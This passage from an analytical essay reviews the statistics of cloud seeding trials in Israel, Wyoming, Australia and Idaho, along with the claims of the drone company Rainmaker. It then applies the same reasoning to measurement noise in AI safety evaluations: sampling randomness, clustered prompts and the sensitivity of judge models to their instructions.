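Rangno and Hobbs argued that during Israel 2, rain was naturally heavier over a wide region on the days assigned to seeding in the north. This made seeding appear to increase rain in the north and, because the days assigned to the south were naturally drier, to reduce it there. The coastal control strip should have corrected for this, but they found that its stations lay in a small pocket where north-seeded days had not been unusually wet, inside a much larger region where those days had been. The experimenters had selected these stations after the trial began, and almost no others would have made the northern gain significant.

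Rangno and Hobbs also disputed the physical basis of the trials, concluding that Israeli clouds contained large droplets and plenty of natural ice at fairly high temperatures. Other researchers measured more than 100 ice crystals per litre at temperatures as high as −10 °C, over ten times what Gagin had reported. The National Academies' committee wrote in 2003 that the Israeli trials had initially provided strong evidence of increased precipitation on the ground, and that Rangno and Hobbs's paper had started the scientific debate about them.

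In *Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations*, Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2010) recalculated the results of Israel 2 with their own rainfall data and confirmed a gain of about 12% in the north. They then made the same comparison for central Israel, about 100 km to the south, still grouping days by whether aircraft had seeded the north.

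| Area | Inland rain, seeded ÷ unseeded days | Coastal rain, seeded ÷ unseeded days | Double ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Central Israel | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

Central Israel had a slightly higher double ratio than the seeded area in the north. Its ratio should have been near 1 if seeding had produced the north's extra inland rain. Levin and colleagues attributed this to the weather. Deep low-pressure systems affected 41% of seeded days but only 28% of unseeded days, and winds averaged 19.2 metres per second on seeded days and 15.9 on unseeded days. Strong winds push rain clouds farther inland and force them up the hills, which increases inland rain more than coastal rain.

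This comparison is weaker than it looks, because aircraft seeded the centre on the days when the north was unseeded. If seeding had reduced rain in the centre, the double ratio there would also have been above 1. The centre can serve as a reference area only if seeding had no effect on it. Levin and colleagues assumed this, citing earlier work by Rosenfeld and others, and the null result of Israel 3 supports their assumption.

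The weather difference is also surprisingly large for a fair draw. With about 190 days in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points in the share of deep lows would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Part of the gap may come from how Levin and colleagues classified the days. In much of their analysis, a day counted as seeded only if aircraft had flown, and crews are more likely to stay on the ground when a storm is weak.

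### The defence of the Israeli trials

Ben-Zvi, Rosenfeld and Givati (2011), in *Comment on "Reassessment of rain experiments and operations in Israel"*, accepted that the weather had favoured the northern days in Israel 2, but pointed out that Rosenfeld and Farbstein (1992) had found that this bias explained less than half of the northern gain. They also objected that Levin and colleagues had ignored Israel 1, whose crossover design should have cancelled such a bias.

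Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2011) responded in the same volume with *Reply to comment by Ben-Zvi, A., D. Rosenfeld and A. Givati*. They argued that anyone who split the northern gain in this way had to split the southern loss too. If weather explained 5 points of the 13% gain, it would explain about 6 points of the 15% loss, and seeding would have caused the other 9. Yet Israel 3 found no such harm in the south in twenty years. They also doubted that anyone could measure the bias so precisely, since twenty weather variables explained only about 43% of the variation in how rain divides between hills and coast.

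This is a good argument, though it assumes that seeding in the south would have had the same effect in both trials. The gain in the north and the loss in the south came from the same random draw. Anyone who dismisses the loss as chance needs a reason to treat the gain differently, other than having hoped for it.

Ben-Zvi and his co-authors had a stronger case on Israel 1. A crossover comparison does cancel extra rain that falls equally on both areas, but not weather that happens to favour the area being seeded. Levin and colleagues noted that the significant result came mainly from the central area, where seeded days were much rainier. An analysis in 1973 had found an even more significant increase beyond that area, in Jordan. Considered alone, Israel 1's p-value of 0.009 is still fairly strong evidence, but it was one of many trials. Americans had begun 15 randomized field experiments by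 1963. If researchers ran that many trials of a useless treatment, the chance of at least one reaching that p-value would be about one in eight.

Rangno and Hobbs went back to the original records for Climax, but nobody can now do this for Israel 1, the most favourable trial in the sequence. When Kessler, Cohen and Sharon prepared a report for the water authorities in 2006, they asked for the data behind the daily averages in each sub-area. People connected to the trial told them that the data were backed up on computer tapes and would be difficult, if not impossible, to recover. Levin and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for leaving Israel 1 out.

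### Shrinking estimates from routine seeding

From 1975, crews tried to seed every suitable storm in the north, so analysts had to estimate the effect without random assignment. Nirel and Rosenfeld (1995), in *Estimation of the effect of operational seeding on rain amounts in Israel*, used a historical target-control regression with rainfall on a logarithmic scale. According to Benjamini and colleagues, the estimated gains in rainfall for the years to 1990 were between 6 and 11%. The gain disappeared when other analysts extended the record to 2002. Levin and colleagues compared 1,088 seeded days with 1,301 unseeded ones between 1949 and 2007 and found a double ratio of 1.00, which indicates no seeding effect.

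Givati and Rosenfeld thought that air pollution had hidden a real effect of seeding. In their view, smoke and exhaust from the coastal cities had been reducing rainfall over the hills and seeding had partly made up for the loss, so a comparison with cleaner earlier decades would make seeding look useless. Alpert, Halfon and Levin (2008), in *Does Air Pollution Really Suppress Precipitation in Israel?*, found that rainfall had not changed significantly at most mountain stations. According to Levin and colleagues, the long-term decline in the ratio of mountain to coastal rain appeared only in comparisons with stations slightly inland from the shore, where rain had increased, probably because of the cities. They added that on seeded days the ratio had fallen sharply between 1975 and 1978, just after the randomized trial ended. Slowly rising pollution would not cause a sudden drop, but the ratio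 would fall suddenly if chance had raised it on seeded days during the trial.

Both sides were relying on historical comparisons, which cannot show whether an effect this small is real. Levin and colleagues divided the record into periods with equal amounts of coastal rain, each as long as the unseeded part of Israel 2. In the Hula Valley, the ratio of inland to coastal rain on seeded days ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 across these periods. A gain of 6% would be indistinguishable from variation of that size. The result also depended on the method used. The 2006 report found some gain with a regression but none with a double ratio.

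The subgroup results were no clearer. The 2006 report found small gains on days with light rain and losses on days with heavy rain. Levin and colleagues found a faint opposite pattern, with a double ratio of 1.03 under deep lows and slightly below 1 in light disturbances.

### The design of Israel 4

By the late 2000s the Water Authority had practical reasons to find out whether seeding worked. Israel had begun desalinating seawater on a large scale, so the authority could compare the price of water from seeding with that of desalinated water. Freud, Koussevitzky and colleagues (2015), in *Cloud microphysical background for the Israel-4 cloud seeding experiment*, add that confidence in the statistics had weakened because nobody had physical evidence for what caused the gains in the north.

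Researchers therefore studied the clouds before starting another trial. On 27 research flights, they found that clouds over the hills often held a lot of supercooled water. Other researchers found extra silver in rainwater from the target area, so at least some of the silver iodide was reaching the clouds.

Israel 4 began in late 2013. It targeted the land around the Sea of Galilee, where 36 gauges were to measure the rainfall. A day was suitable if it met nine conditions, including a forecast of at least 2 mm of rain over the target, wind blowing towards it, and an available aircraft. Crews seeded from the air and from 16 generators on the ground. Each experimental unit was normally one day, but if the weather became suitable only late in the day, staff counted that day and the next as one unit.

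The staff opened a sealed envelope only after declaring a unit suitable. Statisticians had prepared the envelopes so that seven of every 14 one-day units would be seeded, and had kept this rule from the staff. Staff who knew it could have guessed what the last envelopes in each group said, as participants in Montana could guess whether the second cloud of a pair would be seeded.

The team analysed the results by assigned treatment, which medical researchers call "intention to treat". A unit counted as seeded if the instruction in its envelope was to seed, whatever happened afterwards. One day assigned to seeding stayed in the seeded group even though the clouds never became good enough for the aircraft to fly. Similar days must have occurred among the unseeded units, but nobody would have noticed that the aircraft would have stayed on the ground. Removing such days from only the seeded group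 would make seeding look better than it was.

In Levin and colleagues' work on Israel 2, the apparent gain from seeding rose from 12 to 17% when they counted days without flights as unseeded and dropped days with only scattered rain. AI researchers face a similar temptation to leave out a training run with a safety intervention when it goes wrong.

The team tested the result with the shuffling test described for the valley, redrawing the assignments 10,000 times under the trial's own rules. Someone had mistakenly supplied duplicate envelopes, so four assignments had each been used twice. To reproduce this, the team gave units that shared an envelope number the same treatment as each other in every redraw.

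The steering committee also had to decide when it could stop the trial early. If seeding worked well, a long trial would lose the extra rain that seeding could have produced on the half of suitable days left unseeded. But checking the results twice and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 would raise the false-positive rate to about 8%. The committee therefore required a p-value below 0.001 to declare success after four years, and one below 0.049 at the end. The two thresholds add up to 0.05, so the overall false-positive rate could not exceed 5%.

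### Using a forecast as the control

Unlike the earlier trials, Israel 4 used a computer forecast for the target area as its control variate. Israel 2 had used rain on the coast, and early plans for Israel 4 did too, but the team then found that the forecast followed rain in the target area more closely than the coastal gauges did. In one part of the target, the correlation was 0.81 for the forecast and 0.69 for the coast.

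Drifting silver iodide also cannot affect a forecast, and nobody can choose a convenient set of stations, as the earlier researchers seem to have done. The forecasts were about 12% too low on average, but this error cancels in the double ratio.

On unseeded days during the trial, rain had a correlation of 0.85 with the forecast but only 0.65 with the coastal control. If target and control vary about equally, the variance formula for the double ratio implies that the forecast leaves 30% of the natural variance and the coastal control leaves 70%. A trial with the coastal control would therefore have needed more than twice as many days for the same precision.

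The trial ended in 2020 with 206 units, 103 in each group. The averages for the main target were:

| | Seeded units | Unseeded units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in the target area | 15.77 mm | 13.27 mm | 1.19 |
| Forecast rain | 11.90 mm | 10.21 mm | 1.17 |

Seeded units had 19% more rain than unseeded ones, a larger difference than the gains reported from Israel 1 and Israel 2. But forecasts that took no account of seeding were also 17% higher for the seeded units, which had again fallen on wetter days by chance. Dividing the rainfall ratio by the forecast ratio leaves an estimated gain of 1.8%, with a 95% interval from −11% to +16% and a p-value of 0.40. The same calculation gave ratios of 1.05, 0.98 and 0.98 for the three parts of the target.

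Without the forecasts, an analyst would have estimated a gain of 19%, with a standard error of roughly 13 percentage points. That would not have been significant either (p-value about 0.09), but supporters of a programme that had run for 38 years would probably have found it encouraging. They might have asked for a few more seasons or looked for the kind of day with the largest gain.

### What a result of 1.8% rules out

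Benjamini and colleagues had planned for about 300 units, which would give 80% power to detect a gain of 20%. They got a third fewer, partly because some winters were dry and partly because a technical problem grounded the seeding aircraft for about a month. The standard error was still about what the plan required, at 0.07 on the log scale, and the better forecasts may have helped keep it that low.

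The table shows what this standard error implies for different true gains.

| True gain | Chance that Israel 4 would find a significant gain | Chance of an estimate of 1.8% or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 10% | 39% | 13% |
| 15% | 64% | 4% |
| 20% | 83% | 1% |

Israel 4 is therefore good evidence against a gain of 20% and fairly good evidence against the 15% reported from Israel 1, at least for the clouds and methods of the 2010s. It is much weaker evidence against a gain of 10%. If the true gain were 10%, a trial like this would fail to detect it more often than not, and a result as low as 1.8% would not be very surprising.

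The estimate is also specific to the way the programme carried out seeding. Aircraft took about two hours to reach the flight line after a decision to seed, and then needed time to fly up and down it, so only a small fraction of the suitable clouds received any silver iodide. The trial also left out days with little forecast rain, because the extra water would not have paid for the flight. Yet several studies suggest that seeding works best when clouds are naturally inefficient at making rain. Measuring the largest effect that seeding can have would have required a different trial, but the Water Authority needed to know the effect of the programme it was paying for.

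The team changed its forecast model during the trial. It began with WRF and later switched to COSMO, which it ran for every day since the start. After Climax, any change of control in the middle of a trial deserves suspicion. But the team chose COSMO because it followed rainfall more closely on unseeded days. That criterion doesn't involve the seeded days, so it gives no direct way of picking the model with the preferred answer. Still, the committee was reviewing the results every year, and the published estimate uses COSMO alone. It would have been better to name a rule for replacing the model before the first envelope, or to publish the double ratio under both models.

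Two of the paper's authors, Givati and Rosenfeld, had defended the earlier trials in print, so any bias they had probably wasn't towards finding no effect. The team put its data and code online, so critics can repeat the Israel 4 analysis, which they can't do for Israel 1.

### Stopping after seven years

The committee ended Israel 4 after seven of the eight years it had planned, because the result was poor. Stopping for that reason cannot produce a false positive, though it could in principle hide a real effect that an eighth year would have shown. Stopping early because of a good result is risky, since researchers are most likely to do it when luck has made the effect look larger than it is.

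Benjamini and colleagues worked out how likely that was. On the log scale, the result after eight years would be close to

(7/8) × result so far + (1/8) × result for year eight

The final double ratio needed to reach about 1.113 to be significant. To raise it that far from 1.018, year eight alone would have needed a double ratio of about 2.1, as though seeding had doubled the rain. Even if seeding truly increased rainfall by 25%, the chance of reaching significance was only 0.3%.

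The calculation justified saving the cost of another winter, but it added no evidence against a modest gain, because a trial that cannot become statistically significant in its last year may be too small to detect one.

### Why the Water Authority stopped seeding

The authority could justify ending seeding on economic grounds without proving that it had no effect. According to Israel National News, the authority calculated that an increase of 1.8% would bring about 5 million cubic metres of water a year to the Sea of Galilee and the groundwater around it. Its economists found that seeding cost more than this water was worth and that stopping would save over 3 million shekels a year.

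If the amount of water rises in proportion to the gain, each extra percentage point is worth about 2.8 million cubic metres, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 31 million cubic metres a year to a gain of 44 million. The authority had to decide despite this uncertainty. At its best estimate, the extra water was not worth the cost of seeding, and the earlier trials gave it little reason to expect more. Before Israel 4, the official reason to continue seeding had been a gain of 13 to 15%. Once that figure had lost its support, those who wanted to continue needed to show that a smaller gain was real.

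The choice was easier because the lake was nearly full after two wet winters, and the authority did not expect to need the extra water for another three years. Globes' *Cloud seeding halted as Kinneret rises* (2021), which uses the lake's Hebrew name, gave the high water as the main reason for the halt. The lake was 85 cm below its maximum, and managers were preparing to open a dam if necessary to let water out.

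That reason no longer holds. Ashkenazi (2026), in *Israel's natural water reserves hit 100-year low after two years of drought*, reports that the water available to the lake over two seasons was the lowest in a century of measurements. Scarcity raises the value of each cubic metre, so the economists' calculation might come out differently today. But the figure of 5 million cubic metres would be just as uncertain, and Israel can now get more water by desalinating seawater, a method known to work.

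Another trial could narrow the range, but only slowly. With the precision of Israel 4, a trial would need about 690 units to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% gain. Israel 4 collected about 29 units a year, so collecting that many would take 23 years.

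## Snow seen to form, yield still uncertain, 2003–2026

In 1978 the US government spent about $68 million, in 2024 dollars, on weather modification. GAO reports that the government cut this funding by the 1980s because the results were inconclusive. In 2003, a National Academies committee found that researchers were using random assignment and blinding more often, but that most randomized trials still hadn't produced enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis. Researchers had commonly concluded that physical measurements suggested an effect but that they had too little data to confirm it. The committee thought newer radars and computer models might help, especially with winter clouds over mountains.

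Operators kept seeding. *Glaciogenic Seeding of Cold-Season Orographic Clouds to Enhance Precipitation* (Geerts and Rauber, 2022) reports that public enthusiasm stayed high despite the committee's doubts, and that ten years later the Weather Modification Association was quoting gains of 5 to 15%. Operators commonly argue that seeding is so cheap that a 1% gain would pay for it. The committee had asked whether anyone had shown that seeding adds precipitation, but a water manager may only want to know whether it is a reasonable bet.

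### Two more trials on mountain snow

Ranchers and farmers in Wyoming wanted to know whether seeding could add to the snow that feeds their rivers, and the state began a pilot project in 2004. The Wyoming Water Development Office followed the committee's guidance by combining a statistical trial with physical measurements and computer models. The trial used a crossover design on two similar mountain ranges, the Medicine Bow and the Sierra Madre. In each four-hour unit over six winters, ground-based generators seeded one range, chosen at random.

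The planners expected a gain of 15 to 20%, calculated that they would need 100 to 150 units, and got 118. Xue and Rasmussen (2018), in *Design of the Ensemble Seeding Simulations for the Randomized Seeding Experiments*, give the overall result as a ratio of about 1.03, or a 3% gain, with large differences between winters. *Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project (WWMPP) using two approaches* (2018) reports that this was not enough to reject the null hypothesis.

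If the planners aimed for the usual 80% power to detect a gain of about 17%, the standard error was about 6 percentage points. The 95% interval would then run from roughly −8% to +15%, much like Israel 4's. A single winter of 20 units would have a standard error of about 14 points, so the ratio would have varied widely between winters even if seeding had the same effect every year.

Wyoming's result is fairly good evidence against the gain its planners had hoped for, but almost no evidence against a gain of 3 or 5%. Geerts and Rauber write that the real effect seems to have been so small that the trial would have needed over 1,000 units to detect it. Collecting that many would have taken more than fifty years at Wyoming's pace.

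Researchers in Australia's Snowy Mountains ran a trial of similar size, with 107 five-hour units over five winters. They also seeded from the ground, with two seeded units for every unseeded one. This uneven split gave about the same precision as 95 evenly divided units. The gauges showed a gain, but it did not reach the significance level the researchers had set beforehand. In both trials, strong winds made snowfall hard to measure accurately.

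Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding*, nevertheless cite a 2017 reanalysis of the Australian trial as one of the few studies to find a significant increase. But the reanalysis came after the planned test had missed its threshold, so it counts as exploratory. The small positive estimates from Wyoming, Australia and Israel 4 are together only weak evidence that seeding works, because three trials would all come out positive one time in eight even if seeding did nothing.

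### Drawing a zigzag in the clouds

During the Wyoming trial, scientists also used radar to study storms that crews had seeded over the same mountains but outside the trial. They saw signs of extra snow, but the seeded part of the cloud did not clearly stand out in any of the storms. Smoke from the generators often stayed close to the ground and spread in complicated patterns, and research aircraft could not safely fly low enough to sample it.

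The next project solved this problem by seeding from an aircraft. The Seeded and Natural Orographic Wintertime Clouds experiment, or SNOWIE, ran from January to March 2017 over the Payette basin in Idaho. ("Orographic" clouds form when wind pushes air up a mountain.) Idaho Power, an electricity company, was already seeding clouds there to supply more water to its hydroelectric dams.

*A Transformational Approach to Winter Orographic Weather Modification Research* (Tessendorf, French and colleagues, 2019) describes the flights. The seeding aircraft flew back and forth across the wind, burning silver iodide flares along a track about 50 km long. The wind carried each line of particles away while the aircraft turned for its next pass, so the silver iodide spread downwind in a zigzag. A second aircraft flew along the wind through the zigzag, measuring droplets and ice. It made at least one pass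 before seeding began, to measure the natural cloud. Two radars on mountain ridges scanned the cloud from below.

The team seeded whenever conditions were suitable, without random assignment, but it could compare the seeded lines with the cloud between them, which had received no silver iodide. Natural storms could produce a weekly cycle like Langmuir's, but they are very unlikely to produce a zigzag that matches an aircraft's track and appears downwind of it at the right time.

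On three days in January, the radars showed these lines. They drifted with the wind, widened, and brought snow to the ground. On 20 January, a gauge at Silver Creek recorded 0.28 mm of water as the lines passed and nothing before or after. SNOWIE had followed the process from the flare to the snow gauge. The Montana trial, HIPLEX-1, had tried to follow the same kind of sequence but never measured rain on the ground.

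This is much stronger evidence than the early experimenters had. Geerts and Rauber point out that seeding may not have caused the grooves in the famous 1940s photographs of seeded clouds, because an aircraft's propellers can create ice and its wake can clear a path through cloud.

### Turning radar echoes into water

Friedrich and colleagues then estimated how much water the lines had brought down. They first removed by hand the echoes that did not belong to the lines. To convert the strength of the remaining echoes, Z, into a snowfall rate, S, they used a standard relation:

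Z = aSᵇ

Here S is in millimetres of water per hour, and a and b depend on the kind of snow. The team chose values for each day that made the radar estimate match the gauges, then added up the snowfall across the area and over time.

The choice of values makes a large difference. The best match for 20 January was Z = 234S², so an echo with a Z of 100 meant 0.65 mm an hour. Other plausible values for that day give 0.47 or 1.19 mm an hour for the same echo. The team therefore repeated the calculation with many combinations of values to get the ranges below. An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,230 cubic metres.

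| Day in January 2017 | Time spent seeding | Estimated water | Range covering 90% of combinations | Average depth where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19th | 20 minutes | 100 acre-feet | 64 to 157 | 0.05 mm |
| 20th | 86 minutes | 196 acre-feet | 146 to 354 | 0.13 mm |
| 31st | 24 minutes | 275 acre-feet | 152 to 389 | 0.14 mm |

The gauges also had problems. On 31 January, one of two side-by-side gauges at Silver Creek recorded 0.25 mm as the lines passed and no snow just before or after, while the other recorded almost continuous light snow with no noticeable increase. The researchers relied on the first because the radar clearly showed the lines overhead. This is reasonable for deciding whether the lines produced snow, but it makes the volume for that day less certain.

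Idaho Power paid for the seeding aircraft and employed four of the paper's twelve authors, so it had an interest in the result. But the team put its data in a public archive, where critics can check the estimates.

### Why the clear cases came from clouds that barely snowed

SNOWIE had 24 observing periods, and Geerts and Rauber count 18 cases of seeding from the air. The team stopped seeding in early March because the winter had already brought so much snow. Only three of the 18 cases allowed an unambiguous estimate of how much snow seeding added, and in all three the clouds were producing little or no snow naturally.

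One reason is that radar cannot pick out seeding in a cloud that is already snowing. A later analysis by SNOWIE researchers found that seeding would have to strengthen the echo by 5 decibels, roughly tripling Z, to stand out from natural variation. Under the relation for 20 January, snowfall rises with the square root of Z, so the snowfall rate would have to increase by nearly 80%. The radar would not detect a 10% gain in a heavy snowstorm. On the days without clear lines, seeding may have had no effect, or one that the radar could not detect.

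Silver iodide can also add more in clouds with little natural ice, so the three clear cases probably overstate what seeding does in an average storm. On 20 January there was no natural snow in the area, so the percentage gain was infinite.

Another study from the project has since described zigzag lines on 11 January. The seeded parts of the cloud had about 30% less liquid water and more large ice particles than the unseeded parts, and snow developed within 15 to 40 minutes. This adds to the evidence that seeding turns supercooled water into snow, but it does little to show how often it does so.

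### From three days to a whole winter

Water managers care about how much seeding adds over a winter. Suppose a basin normally gets 600 mm of winter precipitation and its manager hopes for 5% more, or 30 mm. At the rates in the table, this would take about 85 to 330 hours of successful seeding. That isn't obviously impossible, but it assumes that suitable clouds are available for all those hours and respond as well as those in SNOWIE's three best cases. An outside scientist also told Derouin (2020), in *Researchers quantify a seeded snowpack*, that adding precipitation at one point is different from adding it across a basin.

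Operators often report a percentage gain in snow without making clear whether it applies to seeded storms or to the whole winter. If suitable storms bring a third of the winter's snow, a gain of 9% in those storms adds only 3% to the total. Idaho Power puts its average gain at about 10%, according to National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West's Water Crisis?* (2026). But Geerts and Rauber, who both worked on SNOWIE, wrote in 2022 that no study had firmly measured the full effect of either airborne or ground-based seeding over a season.

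They would rather estimate it with computer models than run more randomized trials, which they consider too slow and expensive. A model can run the same storm with and without seeding, which removes natural variation from the comparison. *A Numerical Evaluation of the Impact of Operational Ground-Based Glaciogenic Cloud Seeding* applies this method to 190 seeded storms over ten winters in Wyoming's Wind River Range.

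The estimate's accuracy depends on the model's, though, and supercooled water is one of the hardest things for weather models to predict. Modellers reproduced the seeding effect in one of SNOWIE's three clear cases, but only after adjusting the wind to get the natural cloud right. Simulating more storms will not remove an error that the model makes in all of them. Geerts and Rauber are right that a trial able to detect a 3% gain would take decades, but unless some storms are left unseeded at random, it will be hard to tell whether the models' estimates for a whole winter are right.

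AI researchers can face the same problem. A test on a few well-chosen prompts can show that an intervention changes a model's behaviour, but not how much harmful behaviour it prevents in ordinary use.

### Rainmaker's drones

Rainmaker, a company founded in 2023 by Augustus Doricko, releases silver iodide from drones, which avoids the danger of flying crewed aircraft into icy clouds. The company says it first provably made snow in January 2026, after two years of trial and error. National Geographic reports that the company claims to have produced 143 million gallons of water early in the year, and 19 million more over three hours in Alaska in August.

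The 143 million gallons come to about 440 acre-feet, less than the 571 acre-feet that Friedrich and colleagues estimated for SNOWIE's three days. California's largest desalination plant, at Carlsbad, can produce 143 million gallons in about three days. Doricko told ABC News, in *Drones hold secret to producing more rain, engineers say* (2026), that he hopes to produce more water this winter than all of California's desalination capacity combined. Matching Carlsbad alone for 90 days would take about 4.5 billion gallons, more than thirty times the amount claimed for early 2026.

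Rainmaker's *Validation Report* explains how the company estimated the Alaskan figure. On 23 August, its drones flew seven seeding missions, and its researchers identified seven seeding signatures on a national weather network radar. They estimated from these echoes that seeding had produced 45 to 65 acre-feet of water, using a method similar to that of Friedrich and colleagues.

Finding an echo for every mission is encouraging if each echo appeared at the time and place that the drone's flight predicted. But natural precipitation was still falling, though weakening. Friedrich and colleagues had used their method only where there was little or no natural precipitation, because otherwise it is hard to tell how much of an echo is due to seeding. If the range of 45 to 65 acre-feet reflects only different ways of estimating water from echoes, it leaves out the larger uncertainty about how much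 of the echo seeding caused.

Katja Friedrich sees promise in the drones but is sceptical of Rainmaker's numbers. She told National Geographic that SNOWIE had shown scientists could make snow and measure it, "but really the amount is not as much as we hoped for". She worries that people are overselling cloud seeding because of the water crisis, though she says the West has no other solution.

Rainmaker could resolve much of this doubt cheaply. It could fly 14 missions, choose seven at random to carry dummy flares, and ask an outside analyst to pick out the seven real ones from the radar images and flight tracks. An analyst who was guessing would have a 1 in 3,432 chance of getting them all right. This would test whether the echoes come from the silver iodide without requiring decades of rainfall records, but it would not show how much water a winter of flights adds.

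### Paying for a gain nobody has measured

The operators' argument that a small gain is enough merits serious consideration. Suppose seeding costs $1 million a year in a basin where snow normally supplies a million acre-feet of water, and each extra acre-foot is worth $200. A 1% gain would add 10,000 acre-feet, worth $2 million, if all of it reached the rivers. A manager who thinks no effect and a 3% gain are equally likely should expect an average gain of 15,000 acre-feet, worth $3 million.

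This manager would be right to pay for seeding, even though no trial has found a statistically significant gain of that size. Significance tests are not designed to decide whether a cheap gamble is worth taking, and waiting for certainty could mean going without the extra water for decades.

However, the manager still needs evidence for the estimate. At Wyoming's level of precision, detecting a 1% gain would take nearly 30,000 units, or about 1,500 years. A trial is therefore very unlikely to show that a programme fails to deliver 1%, so operators can claim that gain with little risk of being disproved. Seeding could also reduce precipitation, and if it does add snow, some of that snow will evaporate or soak into the ground. In Israel, where the water authority did compare costs and benefits, an estimated gain of 1.8% was not worth the money.

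Funding a programme before anyone knows its yield can also make the yield harder to measure. Once crews seed every suitable storm, they have no unseeded storms for comparison, as happened in northern Israel for 38 years. Stakeholders told GAO that operators who evaluate their own work may have an interest in good results, since these can lead to contract extensions. Some contracts require no independent evaluation and measure success by the number of seeding operations completed. Geerts and Rauber add that public confidence in seeding may discourage spending on the instruments needed to evaluate it.

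Evaluations of existing programmes have not settled the question. GAO cites an analysis of North Dakota's seeding programme from 1977 to 2018 that found an average gain of 3% across nine cases, two of which were significant at the 10% level. If seeding did nothing and the cases were independent, at least two would reach that level about 23% of the time.

Even basic records of where and when seeding took place are poor. Operators must report their work to NOAA, but GAO found that some may report inconsistent information or not report at all, according to E&E News' *NOAA must ramp up oversight of weather modification, GAO says*. GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) urges NOAA to strengthen its oversight so that the information is reliable.

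Meanwhile, governments continue to fund cloud seeding. Utah approved $12 million for it in 2023, on top of $5 million a year, and the federal government gave $2.4 million for seeding to benefit the Colorado River. Karen Howard, who directed GAO's 2024 study, told the Arizona Daily Star that "we have no estimate" of how much new water seeding could bring to the river's basin.

Drought makes the problem worse, because sponsors most want to seed in dry years, when suitable clouds are scarcest, and are then least willing to leave any unseeded.

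A programme could learn more by randomly leaving one in five suitable storms unseeded, which would lose it only about a fifth of the water that seeding adds. At 20 storms a year, it would have 200 after ten years, giving the same precision as 128 split evenly between seeded and unseeded. That is slightly more than Wyoming's whole trial had. This would be too few to distinguish a 1% gain from none, but a sponsor who had been promised 15% could use the results to check whether the gain was falling short.

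## How much noise AI safety tests carry, 2024–2026

A developer usually tests a safety intervention by comparing a model with the intervention to the same model without it. Both versions receive the same few hundred prompts, many of which ask for something harmful. A judge, often another language model, labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the developer compares the two versions' rates of harmful answers.

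An AI developer can give the treated and untreated models exactly the same prompts, which in one way makes this a better experiment than any cloud seeding trial, since nobody can both seed a storm and leave it alone. But the measured rates also depend on factors unrelated to the intervention, and some of these can change a rate by more than the intervention does.

### Different answers to the same prompt

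Language models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choices are, and a random seed fixes the particular choices. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026, revised from a December 2025 version) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, using four temperatures and five seeds. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial help and full help. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got answers in more than one category.

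That figure overstates the noise in a model's overall score. A request counts as flipped if even one of its 20 answers differs, so a request that the model complies with 5% of the time has a 64% chance of flipping. Random flips also largely cancel out in an average. If one request in ten were a coin toss and the rest never changed, the rate of harmful answers over 876 requests would typically vary by only about half a percentage point between runs.

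For one of the four models, Larsen compared single answers with the majority of five answers given at the same temperature. They matched for 98.7% of requests at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, and for 90.3% at temperature 1. All four models were small, and larger ones may answer more consistently.

The flips matter more when an attacker can repeat a request. Among requests that a model had fully answered at least once, the typical one would take about two tries to get a full answer. A developer therefore needs to decide beforehand whether the primary outcome is the share of answers that are harmful or the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer within, say, ten tries, because an intervention could halve the first while barely changing the second.

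### The choice of prompts

A different set of prompts would have given a different rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treated the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population, which let AI researchers use the standard errors that other sciences already relied on. If a model gives one answer to each of n independent prompts and a share p of the answers are harmful, the standard error is

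√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a harmful rate of 10% on 400 prompts, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 13%. This interval reflects both the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers. Asking each prompt several times reduces only the uncertainty from random answers. For prompts that range evenly from very easy to very hard, Miller calculates that asking twice cuts the variance of the estimate by a third, and that no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Lowering the temperature can make the answers steadier without extra runs, but it changes the behaviour that the developer wanted to measure.

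Prompts are often not independent. Test writers may produce dozens of variations on one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others, much as thirty rain gauges record the same storm. A clustered standard error accounts for this by treating each family of related prompts as one independent unit. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

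Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a simple approximation. Divide the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 500 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

Developers also have to make clear what they counted. Kaur cites the published safety results for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a harmful answer. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is what users would experience.

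### The judge

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much safety scores change when only the judge's instructions change. Six models answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety test. One judge model then scored the same answers under 12 versions of its instructions, each with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of that difference came from rewording alone. For GPT-4.1, the range was only about 2 points.

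Most of the noise came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is often unclear whether an answer does any harm. The rate for these requests changed by almost 40 points. No other category changed by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not change. Larsen also found that copyright requests got the least consistent answers. A developer could remove much of this noise by reporting copyright separately.

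Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used three judges on another safety test and estimated how much each source contributed to the uncertainty in the average score. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73%, and the wording of their instructions for less than 0.5%. The 73% includes 12 percentage points for wordings that affected one judge differently from another. With a single judge, that would look like an effect of wording, so the small figure for wording does not necessarily contradict Zhang. Three judges are too few to say much about judges in general.

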